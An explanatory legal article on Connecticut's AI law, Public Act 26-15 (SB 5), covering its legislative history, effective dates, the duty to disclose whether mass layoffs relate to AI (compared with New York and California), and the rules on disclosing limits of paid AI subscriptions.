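# Connecticut's AI Responsibility and Transparency Act (SB 5): the duties that began in October 2026 and those that follow

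## What the act is, how it passed and when each duty begins

Connecticut Public Act 26-15 is a state law on artificial intelligence (AI) and social media. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, approved it on May 27, 2026. It passed the legislature as Senate Bill 5, and many lawyers and officials still call it SB 5. It places separate duties on employers, on companies that sell AI subscriptions to consumers, on makers of image, audio and video generators, on developers of the largest AI models, on social media platforms, and on operators of AI companions (chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations). The first duties began on October 1, 2026, and the last begin in early 2028.

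The enacted text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), has 39 sections over 74 pages. Sixteen of them create, define or limit duties for private parties, and the other 23 assign work to state agencies, schools, colleges and study groups. No general part applies to everyone. The business duties have their own definitions, starting dates and, in most cases, enforcement clauses, so a company has to find the sections that apply to it. *SB 5 in Five*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, contrasts these targeted duties with the single framework for high-risk AI that earlier Connecticut bills attempted.

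Public Act 26-15 is known by several names. On May 1, 2026, the day the House of Representatives passed the bill, supporters renamed it the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, or CART Act, a name that does not appear in the law's text. The legislature's AI Caucus used that name in a press release, the Connecticut House Democrats' *AI Caucus Applauds Senate and House Passage of C.A.R.T. Act* (2026). The sponsors' other statement that day kept the official title, and the law firm BCLP uses a third name in *Connecticut's Online Safety Act*.

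### Two failed bills and a deal with the governor

Senator James Maroney, a Milford Democrat who co-chairs the legislature's General Law Committee, was the bill's main author. It was his fourth AI bill in four years. The first, in 2023, required the state government to disclose its own use of AI and passed easily. He ran into difficulty when he tried to regulate private business.

His 2024 bill, Senate Bill 2, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" from July 1, 2025, to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. This means unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage a protected group when someone uses an AI system. Senate Democrats passed the bill 24–12 on a party-line vote, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024). Lamont considered it premature and feared that it would hurt a technology sector the state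 was trying to build. Microsoft and IBM favored the bill, while the Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,000 companies, opposed it. House Speaker Matt Ritter, also a Democrat, never called a vote, which spared Lamont from having to veto the bill. Newsday (2024) reported that a veto threat ended the bill in the last days of the session.

Maroney tried again in 2025 and made more concessions. A late-night revision removed the reference to algorithmic discrimination and exempted health care. The Senate then passed the bill 32–4, with all 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans in favor, CT Mirror (2025) reported. Senator Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat, voted for it but complained of "a glaring hole" where the discrimination language had been. Lamont still objected, worrying about "a patchwork quilt of regulations" across the states, with Connecticut's probably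 stricter and broader than most. His chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, thought it was too early to act and argued that a state with 1% of the country's population should not be among the first to do so. Lamont again threatened a veto and Ritter again kept the bill off the House floor, according to CT Mirror's account of the session (2025). A 2025 privacy law included some of Maroney's ideas and gave consumers a right to opt out of certain automated decisions.

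The 2026 Senate vote was also 32–4, but the governor's position had changed, apparently because the bill now included parts of his own proposals. Lamont had asked for two bills that session. Senate Bill 86 covered AI companions and a "regulatory sandbox", a program under which companies can test products with lighter rules. House Bill 5037, summarized in the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Promoting the Safety of Minors on Social Media Platforms* (2026), restricted personalized social media feeds for minors. On April 21, Maroney replaced the whole text of Senate Bill 5 with an amendment that included parts of both, so Lamont could no longer veto the bill without losing his own proposals. BCLP's lawyers add that growing concern about children's safety online probably helped.

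Maroney also gave up a requirement from the committee version's separate rules on adverse employment decisions, which the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's first analysis of *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) describes. An employer that used an automated tool in such a decision would have had to state the principal reasons for it, including how and how much the tool's output contributed. The employee or applicant could also have examined and corrected personal data that came from someone else. Maroney told Pluribus News, in *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*, that the governor's office had asked for the statement of reasons to be removed.

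The April amendment made other cuts too, though it is less clear who requested them. It removed a proposed right for families to sue operators of AI companions over harm to minors, limits on using AI to impair state employees' union contracts, and a "safe harbor" that would have given some legal protection to AI users who followed approved guidelines. A narrower duty to embed data about a file's origin replaced a duty to mark synthetic content so that consumers could recognize it. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis of the amended *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the additions included the social media rules, new rules for state agencies' use of AI and a pilot program for independent checks on AI models.

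Opponents in the Senate objected to the bill's contents and to the rush to pass it. Stephen Harding, the Republican leader, wanted to leave AI regulation to the federal government. Rob Sampson, a Republican from Wolcott, said "I just got this bill" and that it was the third or fourth complete rewrite in about 24 hours, CT Mirror (2026) reported. He had a point about the rush, because Maroney introduced the replacement text on the afternoon of the vote. Some of the confusion about what the act contains comes from the earlier versions.

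The House debate was calmer. Several Republicans said the new version had addressed their worries about small businesses, and the House passed the bill 131–17 on May 1, with three members not voting. According to CT Mirror's report on the House vote (2026), the bill reached the floor because of the agreement between Maroney and Lamont. Technology trade groups remained opposed. One of them, NetChoice, had urged legislators to wait for a federal framework. Maroney answered that the bill dealt mainly with transparency and drew many of its requirements from existing law.

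### What counts as artificial intelligence

Section 17 defines artificial intelligence as any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs such system receives how to generate outputs" that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The system's objective may be explicit or implicit, and its outputs may include content, decisions, predictions or recommendations.

This definition is very broad. It covers a chatbot, but on an ordinary reading it also covers a spam filter trained on examples, a film recommender and a credit-scoring model. It has no threshold of size, price or risk. Its main limit is probably the word "infers", which arguably excludes a payroll program that only applies formulas its programmers wrote out in full.

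The act's broad definition of AI matters more in some sections than in others. The subscription rules in section 1 cover any product that "uses or incorporates" some form of AI, so a paid photo editor with one AI feature seems to qualify. Section 4 starts from the same definition for AI companions but narrows it with extra conditions and a long list of exclusions. The definition's exact boundary matters less for the layoff disclosure in section 26, because employers must also report whether layoffs relate to "another technological change".

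Several other duties do not depend on section 17. An automated employment tool is technology that processes personal data and whose output is a substantial factor in an employment decision, so a tool can meet this definition even if it is not AI. The social media rules depend on how a platform selects posts for a user, whatever technology it uses. The frontier developer rules use a computing power threshold. Section 37, on the state's inventory of its own AI systems, has a different definition of artificial intelligence, which includes systems designed to "think or act like a human".

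### From a violation to an unfair trade practice

The state enforces most of the business duties through the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), its general consumer protection statute, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business acts. Ordinarily, someone has to show that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. But under sections 1, 5, 6, 12, 15 and 39 of SB 5, a violation of the listed duties automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. If a company fails to give a consumer a required notice, for example, the state does not have to argue separately that the omission was unfair.

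CUTPA normally lets individuals sue as well, but only the Attorney General, William Tong, can enforce these sections, except for section 39, on social media. The frontier developer rules instead have their own civil penalty, and sections 13 and 14 operate through the state's employment discrimination law.

### Effective dates and application dates

Each section of the act becomes law on its effective date. Some sections also set a later application date, when people must begin to comply.

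Among the employment sections, sections 7 to 12 took effect on October 1, 2026, but their notice duties apply only to employers that deploy an automated employment tool on or after October 1, 2027. The developer's duty to supply the employer with information covers tools deployed in the state from that same date. Until then, the definitions are in force but no one has to give notice. Sections 13 and 14 have applied without any such delay since October 1, 2026, so an employer facing a discrimination complaint cannot use its reliance on an automated tool as a defense.

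The act does not expressly settle whether an employer owes notice for a tool it installed before the application date. It defines "deploy" as putting a tool into use, so an employer that installed résumé-screening software in 2025 and still runs it in 2028 might argue that it deployed the software before that date and owes no notice. But section 10 refers to deploying a tool to generate an output for a decision about a particular employee or applicant, which happens again with each decision. That wording suggests that older tools require notice too, which seems the better reading.

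Section 2 covers employees of frontier developers. Its ban on retaliation took effect on October 1, 2026, and the largest developers have until January 1, 2027, to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports.

The full calendar follows. Some sections appear more than once because they take effect on one date and have a deadline or application date on another.

| Date | Sections | What takes effect, begins to apply or falls due |
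|---|---|---|
| Passage (signed May 27, 2026) | 16, 28, 29, 32, 35 | Science-academy liaisons for legislative leaders; AI in the state's economic planning; study of AI and the workforce; health-related AI competition; technology fellow for the Attorney General |
| July 1, 2026 | 17, 18, 23–25, 27, 31, 34 | Main definition of AI; legal basis for the Connecticut AI Academy; AI working group; changes to education, training and research programs |
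| October 1, 2026 | 1, 2, 15, 26 | Subscription notices; protections for frontier developers' employees; provenance data in generated media; AI disclosure with mass-layoff notices |
| October 1, 2026 | 7–12 | Employment-tool sections become law, but their notice duties do not yet apply |
| October 1, 2026 | 13, 14 | Use of an automated tool is no defense to a discrimination complaint |
| October 1, 2026 | 30, 37, 38 | Academy information for families with state "baby bonds"; fuller inventory of state AI systems; limits on state agencies' use and purchase of AI |
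| December 31, 2026 | 17, 37 | Due: establishment of the AI Academy; first fuller inventory |
| January 1, 2027 | 4–6 | Duties of AI companion operators |
| January 1, 2027 | 2 | Due: large frontier developers' anonymous reporting process |
| January 1, 2027 | 19–22 | State agencies begin publicizing the AI Academy |
| January 1, 2027 | 16, 29 | Due: reports by the science-academy liaisons and on AI and the workforce |
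| February 1, 2027 | 18 | Due: AI working group's report |
| July 1, 2027 | 3, 33, 36 | Planning for a regulatory sandbox; independent verification pilot; review of state data for AI use |
| July 1, 2027 | 24 | Due: partnerships to develop AI training programs |
| October 1, 2027 | 8–10 | Employment-tool notices and developers' information duties begin to apply |
| December 31, 2027 | 12 | Last day on which a violation of the employment-tool duties can qualify for a cure period |
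| January 1, 2028 | 39 | Social media rules |
| January 1, 2028 | 3, 36 | Due: sandbox recommendations; review of state data |
| March 1, 2028 | 39 | Due: platforms' first annual public figures on their users |

The cure period, which is time to correct a violation after a notice from the Attorney General and before a lawsuit, is available only for violations on or before December 31, 2027. Employers' notice duties begin to apply on October 1, 2027, so only violations in the first three months could qualify, not fifteen months of violations as the section's effective date suggests.

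The platforms' first report, due on March 1, 2028, must cover the preceding calendar year, 2027, before the social media rules take effect. Readers will therefore learn little about how the rules work from the figures on parental consent and default settings until the second report, in 2029.

The act also sets a few dates for state pilot programs. The Attorney General's technology fellowship ends on June 30, 2029. The verification pilot ends on June 30, 2030, after an evaluation due at the end of 2028.

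### What did not begin in October 2026

The most prominent account to misdate the act's duties came from the Connecticut Attorney General, William Tong, whose office enforces most of the act. His office's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), released on September 16, told consumers that they would have new rights "beginning October 1, 2026". Under the heading of the CART Act, it listed five requirements for chatbots and two for employers. Of those seven, only the rule on employment discrimination began on October 1. The chatbot requirements, in sections 5 and 6, take effect on January 1, 2027. The employer's written notice, in section 10, applies to tools deployed on or after October 1, 2027.

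Tong's office did not attach a date to each item, so October 1 could be read as the starting point for the new laws taken together, though a parent or a job applicant would be unlikely to read it that way. A press release cannot change a statutory date, so an applicant whom an employer screened with an automated tool in November 2026 had no right to notice under section 10.

Lawyers' summaries can also mislead on this point without being wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum says the employment notices start on October 1, 2027, but a few paragraphs later writes that "these requirements take effect October 1, 2026". Both dates are in the act, but a reader who sees only the 2026 date would prepare a year early.

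Earlier drafts of the bill account for other errors. Dechert's *Bipartisan Support For AI Regulation In Connecticut* (2026), which the law firm published six days before Lamont signed, gives October 1 as the starting date and mentions no later one. Its description of hourly reminders, for users of any age, that an AI companion is not human comes from the committee version. Under the enacted section 5, an operator that relies on periodic reminders must give them hourly to minors and every three hours to adults. The sponsors also repeated the committee's wording in the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney, Duff, Delany Statement on House Passing AI Bill* (2026), which says operators must make "reasonable efforts" to detect signs of self-harm. The enacted text requires "evidence-based methods".

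The Connecticut General Assembly's bill history for *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has the right dates for every vote and for the signature, but it also includes the bill's original statement of purpose, which lists an AI Policy Office, a policy director and a workforce research hub that are not in the act. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act Concerning Online Safety (Public Act 26-15)* (2026) dates Lamont's signature to May 11. According to the bill history, the bill was numbered Public Act 26-15 that day and did not reach Lamont until May 14.

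Tong's September list, which he did not present as complete, also left out four duties that businesses had to meet from October 1: notices for AI subscriptions, provenance data in generated media, protections for frontier developers' employees, and disclosure to the state Labor Department of whether a mass layoff is related to AI.

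## Telling the state whether a mass layoff is related to AI

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to announce plant closings and mass layoffs in advance. Since October 1, 2026, Section 26 of SB 5 has required any employer that sends a WARN notice to the state Labor Department to also say whether the layoffs are "related" to its own use of AI or to "another technological change". Every employer that files a notice must answer, even if its layoffs have nothing to do with technology.

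The question concerns the reason for the layoffs. Workforce Bulletin (2026), a blog of the law firm Epstein Becker Green, points out that it also applies to employers that do not use AI to choose whom to lay off. The act covers AI selection tools separately, in its notice requirements for automated employment tools.

### Which layoffs trigger the question

Section 26 has no size threshold of its own, so the federal thresholds decide who must answer. According to the Connecticut Department of Labor's *WARN* page, an employer with 100 or more full-time workers must give 60 days' notice if, within a 30-day period, it does any of the following:

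- closes a facility or an operating unit, costing 50 or more full-time workers their jobs;
- cuts 50 to 499 full-time jobs at a single site, if those workers make up at least 33% of the site's workforce;
- cuts 500 or more full-time jobs at a single site.

Rounds of layoffs within 90 days count together unless the employer can show that each had a separate cause. This prevents an employer from avoiding the law by splitting a large layoff into small ones.

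The federal notice goes to the Labor Department, the town's chief elected official, and the workers' union or, if they have none, each affected worker. The new duty applies to employers that serve notice on or after October 1, 2026, so an employer that gave notice in September of layoffs in November does not appear to have to say whether they are related to AI. With 60 days' notice, the first layoffs the duty covers would ordinarily have come at the end of November.

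### What the section leaves open

The Labor Commissioner is supposed to decide the form in which employers answer. As of early December 2026, the Connecticut Department of Labor appears to have published no form or guidance. In late November, its page *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)* listed what a notice should contain: the site's address, the dates, the number of workers and the people to contact. The list had no item on AI and matched the June 2025 version.

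There also appears to be no public report of a Connecticut notice since October 1 that cites AI. This is weak evidence that no employer has answered yes, because the department publishes a list of WARN notices but section 26 does not require it to publish the answers about AI.

The safer course for an employer is to add a sentence with the answer to the layoff notice, which takes little effort, though it might argue that it owes no answer until the commissioner prescribes the form. The law firm Paul Hastings reads the act as requiring the answer in the notice itself, but the text requires only that the employer disclose it "to the department", so a separate letter would probably do.

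Federal law entitles workers or their union to notice of a mass layoff, but section 26 does not require the employer to tell them whether the layoff is related to AI.

The section also sets no penalty and names no enforcer. Unlike most of the act's business duties, it has no clause tying it to CUTPA. Federal WARN remedies probably do not apply either, because the question about AI is not part of the notice that federal law requires. The state might be able to use a more general law against a false answer, but an employer that ignores the question has little obvious reason to fear a lawsuit.

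The hardest problem is that the act does not define "related", and lawyers have paraphrased it differently. Workforce Bulletin takes it to mean that technology was "a contributing factor". The law firm Nixon Peabody similarly advises employers to work out whether layoffs are attributable "in whole or in part" to AI or other technology. *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes the question more narrowly, as whether the layoffs are "the result of" the technology. The first two readings fit the text better, since "related" ordinarily describes a looser connection than cause and effect.

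It can be hard to judge whether a layoff is even loosely connected to AI. The software company HubSpot announced about 660 layoffs that its chief executive, Yamini Rangan, said were "not driven by AI-related efficiencies", according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. Rangan also said that HubSpot had moved to an AI-focused strategy and needed to move faster. By her account, no software took over the work, but the company's plans for AI were part of the explanation. If HubSpot had to tell Connecticut whether the layoffs were related to AI, it could make a case for yes or no.

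### An example: 90 layoffs at a claims office

Suppose a company that processes insurance claims has 240 full-time employees, all at one site in Connecticut. In spring it adopts software that reads and sorts incoming claims. In autumn it loses a large client, and within a month it lays off 90 people.

WARN applies because the company has more than 100 full-time workers, the 90 layoffs fall between 50 and 499, and they make up 37.5% of the site's workforce. If the company had laid off 75 people, the share would have been about 31%. It then would not have had to give federal notice, and so would not have had to answer the question about AI, unless it had closed a whole unit or cut at least five more jobs within 90 days.

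Now suppose that 60 of the 90 worked on the lost client's claims and the other 30 did the sorting that the software now does. The company could argue that the answer is no because losing the client caused every layoff. It kept all 240 people for months after installing the software, and it would have moved the 30 sorters to other work if the client had stayed.

The answer is probably yes. Without the software, the company would still have needed people to sort its remaining clients' claims and would have laid off fewer than 90. The software was therefore a contributing factor, even if it was not the main one. Even if the software did not count as AI, it would be "another technological change".

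Answering only yes would also be misleading. Under Section 26, the employer gives one answer for all the layoffs in the notice and does not have to say how many are related to technology or which technology was involved. Anyone who added up the answers would count all 90 jobs, although the software accounted for at most 30, and could not tell AI from any other new equipment. The commissioner could fix this by asking for more detail on the form. Until then, the company would do best to answer yes and explain how many of the jobs the software accounted for.

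Suppose instead that all 90 people served the lost client, which left because it now processes claims with its own AI. The company's own use of AI then had nothing to do with the layoffs. Whether the company should answer yes depends on whether "another technological change" means any such change or only one that the employer itself made. The text supports both readings.

### New York's checkbox and the missing AI layoffs

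New York has asked employers a similar question since March 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul had the state's labor department add a checkbox to its WARN form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must identify the technology. New York's thresholds are also lower than the federal ones Connecticut relies on. According to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, they cover employers with 50 or more full-time workers that lay off at least 250, or at least 25 if those 25 make up a third of the workers at the site.

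No employer in New York ticked the box in the first year. By February 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had all filed notices and had all discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). The count was still zero in May, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), an article by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth.

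Companies' public announcements are very different. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas tracks the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. The Newsweek article *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January through November 2026, or 21% of the total. That was up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, as well as technology companies.

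The two counts are not directly comparable, because Challenger's covers announcements well beyond New York and the state's covers only formal notices there. The latest dated New York count is also from May 2026, so it misses more than half of the year in which AI-related announcements rose sharply. But employers were already blaming AI for tens of thousands of cuts in 2025, so New York's total of zero still needs an explanation.

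The New York checkbox covers every kind of automation, including robots and ordinary software, and it is hard to believe that none of it contributed to any of the layoffs in more than 750 notices. AI itself may not have been behind them. The Hunton lawyers take that possibility seriously, and the employers gave ordinary reasons such as economic conditions, ended contracts, bankruptcy, a sale or relocation.

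Hochul added the question to the form without a change to the state's WARN statute, so the Hunton lawyers think employers may wonder whether they have to answer it. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) calls the checkbox mandatory. Employers may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether to tick the box when technology was only one of several reasons for the layoff.

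The other likely explanation is that companies are reluctant to link layoffs to AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified this reluctance as an obstacle two months before the checkbox appeared. Companies want to tell investors that AI saves money without telling the public that it eliminates jobs. For example, Fortune (2024) reported that Carol Tomé, chief executive of the delivery company UPS, said new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers.

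The same incentives could make the Challenger figures too high, because a company that attributes its cuts to AI may sound better to investors than one that admits weak sales. Neither number reliably measures how many jobs AI has replaced, though New York's zero is almost certainly too low.

Connecticut's statute requires employers to answer, which removes one of New York's problems. The word "related" is also hard to read as meaning that AI was the only reason for a layoff. But employers have the same motives to answer no, and Connecticut has given them no definition and set no penalty. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed about such rules, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Connecticut will probably get few yes answers until its Labor Department explains the question.

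### California's more detailed notice

California chose a more demanding approach in Senate Bill 951 (SB 951), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had complained in a document titled *SB 951* (2026) that reliable data on AI and layoffs was lacking. The law adds to California's WARN statute, which covers sites with 75 or more workers and defines a mass layoff as 50 or more job losses within 30 days.

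The new duty applies when AI or other automated technology causes a layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. Under the enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the employer must then state in its notice:

- how many layoffs are substantially due to the technology, with the occupations and work locations;
- which of the workers' tasks the technology will take over;
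- what type of AI or other technology it is.

The notice must open with the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement". It goes to the affected workers and to state and local officials. The state must publish summaries of the notices and a statewide total every quarter.

At the claims office in the example, a California employer would have to decide whether software that replaced 30 of the 90 workers was a "substantial part" of the cause. If so, it would have to report the 30 separately and describe their work, which would be far more useful than Connecticut's yes-or-no answer. But Connecticut requires an answer either way, while a California employer that decides AI was not a substantial cause does not have to say so, and the state cannot tell whether it considered the question.

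California's law also allows a penalty of up to $500 for each day that an employer fails to give the required WARN notice. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) confirms that SB 951 left the existing penalties, thresholds and 60-day notice period unchanged. It is less certain whether the daily penalty applies to a notice that arrives on time but omits the details about AI.

Giella reports that the California law takes effect in July 2027, but the enacted text contains no such date. California laws that don't specify a date usually take effect on January 1 of the following year, so employers there would be wise to prepare for January 2027.

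Earlier versions of SB 951 required much more of employers. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), one draft required 90 days' notice when technology displaced 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less, and gave workers at larger employers the first chance at other jobs in the company. A later draft required employers to notify the state when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Legislators dropped that duty too and asked instead for a state report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028.

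### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

The hiring proposal addressed a weakness that Connecticut's rule shares with the other WARN-based rules. The state would not find out if a company used AI to do the work of people who retired or resigned, without laying anyone off, or if it made a series of small cuts that never reached the layoff threshold.

New York's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would cover some of these cases. The AI Labor Information Act would require public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year the jobs and hours they cut because of AI, the positions they left unfilled and the jobs they created. Hochul had not signed it by August 27, when its sponsors publicly urged her to do so (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

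A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require companies and federal agencies nationwide to report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would compile them in a public report, according to Giella. Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in 2025. Two Democratic representatives and Guam's Republican delegate introduced a House version in June 2026. One of them, Sara Jacobs of California, said the data would also cover changes in hiring and retraining.

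Connecticut has not required annual reports of this kind, but section 29 of the act has the University of Connecticut assess ways to track job losses associated with AI.

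## Disclosing the limits of paid AI subscriptions

Paid AI plans often limit use, such as by capping the number of messages or images or by switching to a weaker model after heavy use. Since October 1, 2026, the maker of a large generative AI system has had to disclose such limits to Connecticut consumers in writing before starting, renewing or charging for a subscription. The consumer must also accept the key terms in writing.

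The rule began as section 1 of SB 5, but that section never took effect. The legislature replaced it with a narrower version in House Bill 5222, now Public Act 26-100. The last page of that law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026), repeals both section 1 and section 33 of SB 5. Section 33 set up the pilot program for independent checks on AI models.

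Lamont signed the second law on June 2, six days after SB 5, according to *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions* (2026), an article on Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling. The repeal was already pending when he signed SB 5. The bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026) lists House Bill 5222 as a public act from May 19.

Some accounts still describe the repealed version, which covered any paid product that "uses or incorporates" AI. One is *Connecticut Requires AI Companies to Disclose Subscription Limits*, published in mid-June by the payments news site PYMNTS. It also mentions a 60-day cure period, which section 1 never had.

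### What the notices must contain

The first notice must give a reasonable consumer enough information to decide whether to buy or keep the subscription. According to Inside Privacy, it must cover at least:

- any limits on quantity or quality that the provider may impose, including limits on transcription, on images and on tokens (the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use);
- any limits the provider may impose because of the consumer's conduct, such as a slower service for someone who shares an account;
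- whether the provider has discretion to restrict or remove any function, or to reduce its quantity or quality.

A renewal notice has to cover only new or changed limits for the coming term and any new or changed discretion to reduce the service. If nothing has changed, the rule doesn't require the notice to include anything specific.

The list does not mention changes of model. Moving subscribers to a weaker model would probably count as a limit on quality. It is less clear whether a company imposes a limit when it replaces an old model that some subscribers prefer with a more capable one. The company would say that the service had improved, while a subscriber who had built work around the old model could say that a function was gone. A company can avoid most of this dispute by disclosing at the start that it may replace models.

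That option also shows that the third item may achieve little. The provider must disclose whether it has discretion, but apparently not when or how far it will use that discretion. A sentence such as "we may change or reduce any feature at any time" might be enough, and the provider would not have to repeat it at renewal.

The rule does not expressly require figures. A provider whose usage caps change with demand could explain that without giving a number. But a notice with only the words "usage limits apply" probably would not satisfy the rule, because it would hardly help a reasonable consumer choose between a $20 plan and a $200 one.

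### An example: a cap that falls from 100 messages to 60

Suppose a chatbot that also makes images has several million users. On October 10, a Connecticut resident buys its $20 monthly plan, which has a cap of 100 messages a day, for personal use. Before taking the first payment, the company must disclose the cap and whether it can lower the cap, and the customer must accept the terms in writing.

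For the month that starts on November 10, the company cuts the cap from 100 messages a day to 60. The price stays at $20, so each message costs two-thirds more for a customer who uses the whole allowance. The company must disclose the change before it renews the plan and takes the payment. The rule does not appear to set a minimum notice period, so a notice on the morning of the renewal would be enough if the customer accepted before the charge. It also does not clearly require the company to state the old cap. A good notice would give both numbers, since the customer may not remember the old one.

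Now suppose the company makes the cut mid-month, on October 20. It owes no new notice that day, because notice is due when a subscription starts and when it renews. If the company disclosed its right to lower the cap when it sold the plan, it has complied. If it had that right but left it out of the notice, it broke the rule at the time of sale. If it never had the right, the customer may have an ordinary breach-of-contract claim.

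At the November renewal, the company could argue that it has nothing to disclose because the 60-message cap already applied during the previous term. The better reading compares the new term with the limits the customer accepted, because otherwise a company could avoid every renewal notice by making its cuts the day before renewal. Even under the better reading, someone with an annual plan might wait most of a year for a notice.

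### Whether a subscription can still renew automatically

Connecticut's general law on automatic renewal, set out in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Automatic Renewal and Continuous Services* (2026), lets a business renew a subscription without any action by the customer when the renewal date comes. Under the version in force since July 1, 2026, the business must first get the customer's affirmative consent to automatic renewal. Before renewal, it must disclose the charges and how to cancel. It must also send a reminder every year and let customers who signed up online cancel online.

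According to the trade publication Subscription Insider's *Connecticut Requires Written Acceptance for Certain AI Subscription Renewals* (2026), it appears that a provider cannot renew an AI subscription or charge for it until it has given the notice and received the customer's acceptance. Taken literally, this means that a customer's subscription would end if they overlooked one email.

Good arguments support a milder reading. The consumer has to accept the key terms of the subscription, and someone who accepted them in October has nothing new to accept in November if no limit has changed. The legislature also left the general law in place. If it had meant to end automatic renewal for the most popular AI services, it would probably have said so directly.

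This argument does not work when the limits change. A customer who accepted 100 messages a day has not accepted 60, and silence is not written acceptance. The company could ask customers at sign-up to accept all future changes, but that would make the renewal notice pointless. Under the most sensible reading, a subscription can renew automatically as long as the limits and the provider's discretion stay the same, but a change for the worse needs a new acceptance. In the example, the company could keep the old cap for customers who do not answer. A company that wants no legal risk would ask for acceptance at every renewal.

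The acceptance should be easy to get. Subscription Insider notes that the law does not prescribe a screen, process or button wording. Connecticut generally treats electronic records as writing, so a clearly labeled checkbox should be enough if the company keeps a record of the acceptance.

A renewal notice has to cover only changes, so a customer who subscribed before October 1, 2026 might never receive the full list of limits. But the provider still needs that customer's written acceptance of the key terms, and it may not have one that meets the new rule. The safest course was to send every existing customer the full notice once, at the first renewal after the rule began.

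### Which subscriptions the rule covers

Section 1 as originally passed would almost certainly have covered streaming and navigation services, since film recommenders and route finders fit the act's broad definition of AI. It also set no minimum company size, so a two-person company selling a diary app with one AI feature would have needed written acceptances. The general law on automatic renewal, by contrast, exempts national and global services that consist mainly of audiovisual content, which presumably includes the big film services.

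The replacement applies only to a company that produces a generative AI system and sells it to consumers by subscription. The system must be open to the public for personal use and have more than one million monthly users. The threshold is based on users rather than subscribers, and Inside Privacy describes it without limiting it to Connecticut, so people who use a free version in other states seem to count. If only Connecticut users counted, more than a quarter of the state's population would have to use a system for it to qualify.

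The new law defines a generative AI system as "any technology that uses machine learning to generate ...", so the rule does not cover a streaming service that only recommends existing films. It may cover a paid navigation app that reads out directions in a voice produced by machine learning, because the definition is not limited to products whose main purpose is generating audio. Legislators probably did not have spoken directions in mind, but a large navigation company that charges a subscription has reason to check whether the rule applies.

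The definition may leave out chatbots that produce only text, since text is not an image, audio or video. Legislators evidently had chatbots in mind, because the definition also includes systems that use "natural language processing" and the notice has to cover limits on tokens. But the same part of the definition mentions deep learning. If using one of these techniques were enough for a system to be covered, the definition would again include many of the film recommenders that the legislature had just removed. That part is better read as a list of techniques for making images, audio or video.

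The definition probably fits awkwardly because it is shared with section 15 of SB 5, on provenance data in generated media, where text does not matter. The gap may be small in practice, because most leading chatbots can also make images or speak.

Resellers may fall outside the rule. If a phone company sells a chatbot plan as part of a bundle, the phone company did not create the chatbot, and the chatbot's maker does not sell it to the consumer. A paid photo editor with one AI feature, which the original section 1 would have covered, is now covered only if its maker also created the image generator and has enough users.

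Inside Privacy notes that the definition of a subscription covers any agreement to offer the system to a consumer for a fee or other compensation. A single prepaid year would therefore qualify, even if it does not renew automatically.

The rule also excludes people who use the service for work, according to Subscription Insider. A programmer who pays for a personal plan and uses it on the job would therefore get no protection for that use. Companies cannot easily tell which customers use the service for work, so many will probably send the same notice to every individual subscriber in the state.

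### The limits behind the complaints

AI plans combine a recurring fee with token allowances, image limits, priority access and different model tiers. Providers can change these terms quickly when they release a model or adjust their computing capacity, according to PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI’s Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* (2026).

They have a financial reason to do so, because the computing power for every request costs money. In its June article, PYMNTS reported that a heavy coding session on a $200 plan could use computing worth $600 to $1,500 at the rates developers pay for metered access. Competition makes it hard to cover that cost by raising prices. Google, for instance, lowered the monthly price of AI Plus, its entry-level plan, from $7.99 to $4.99.

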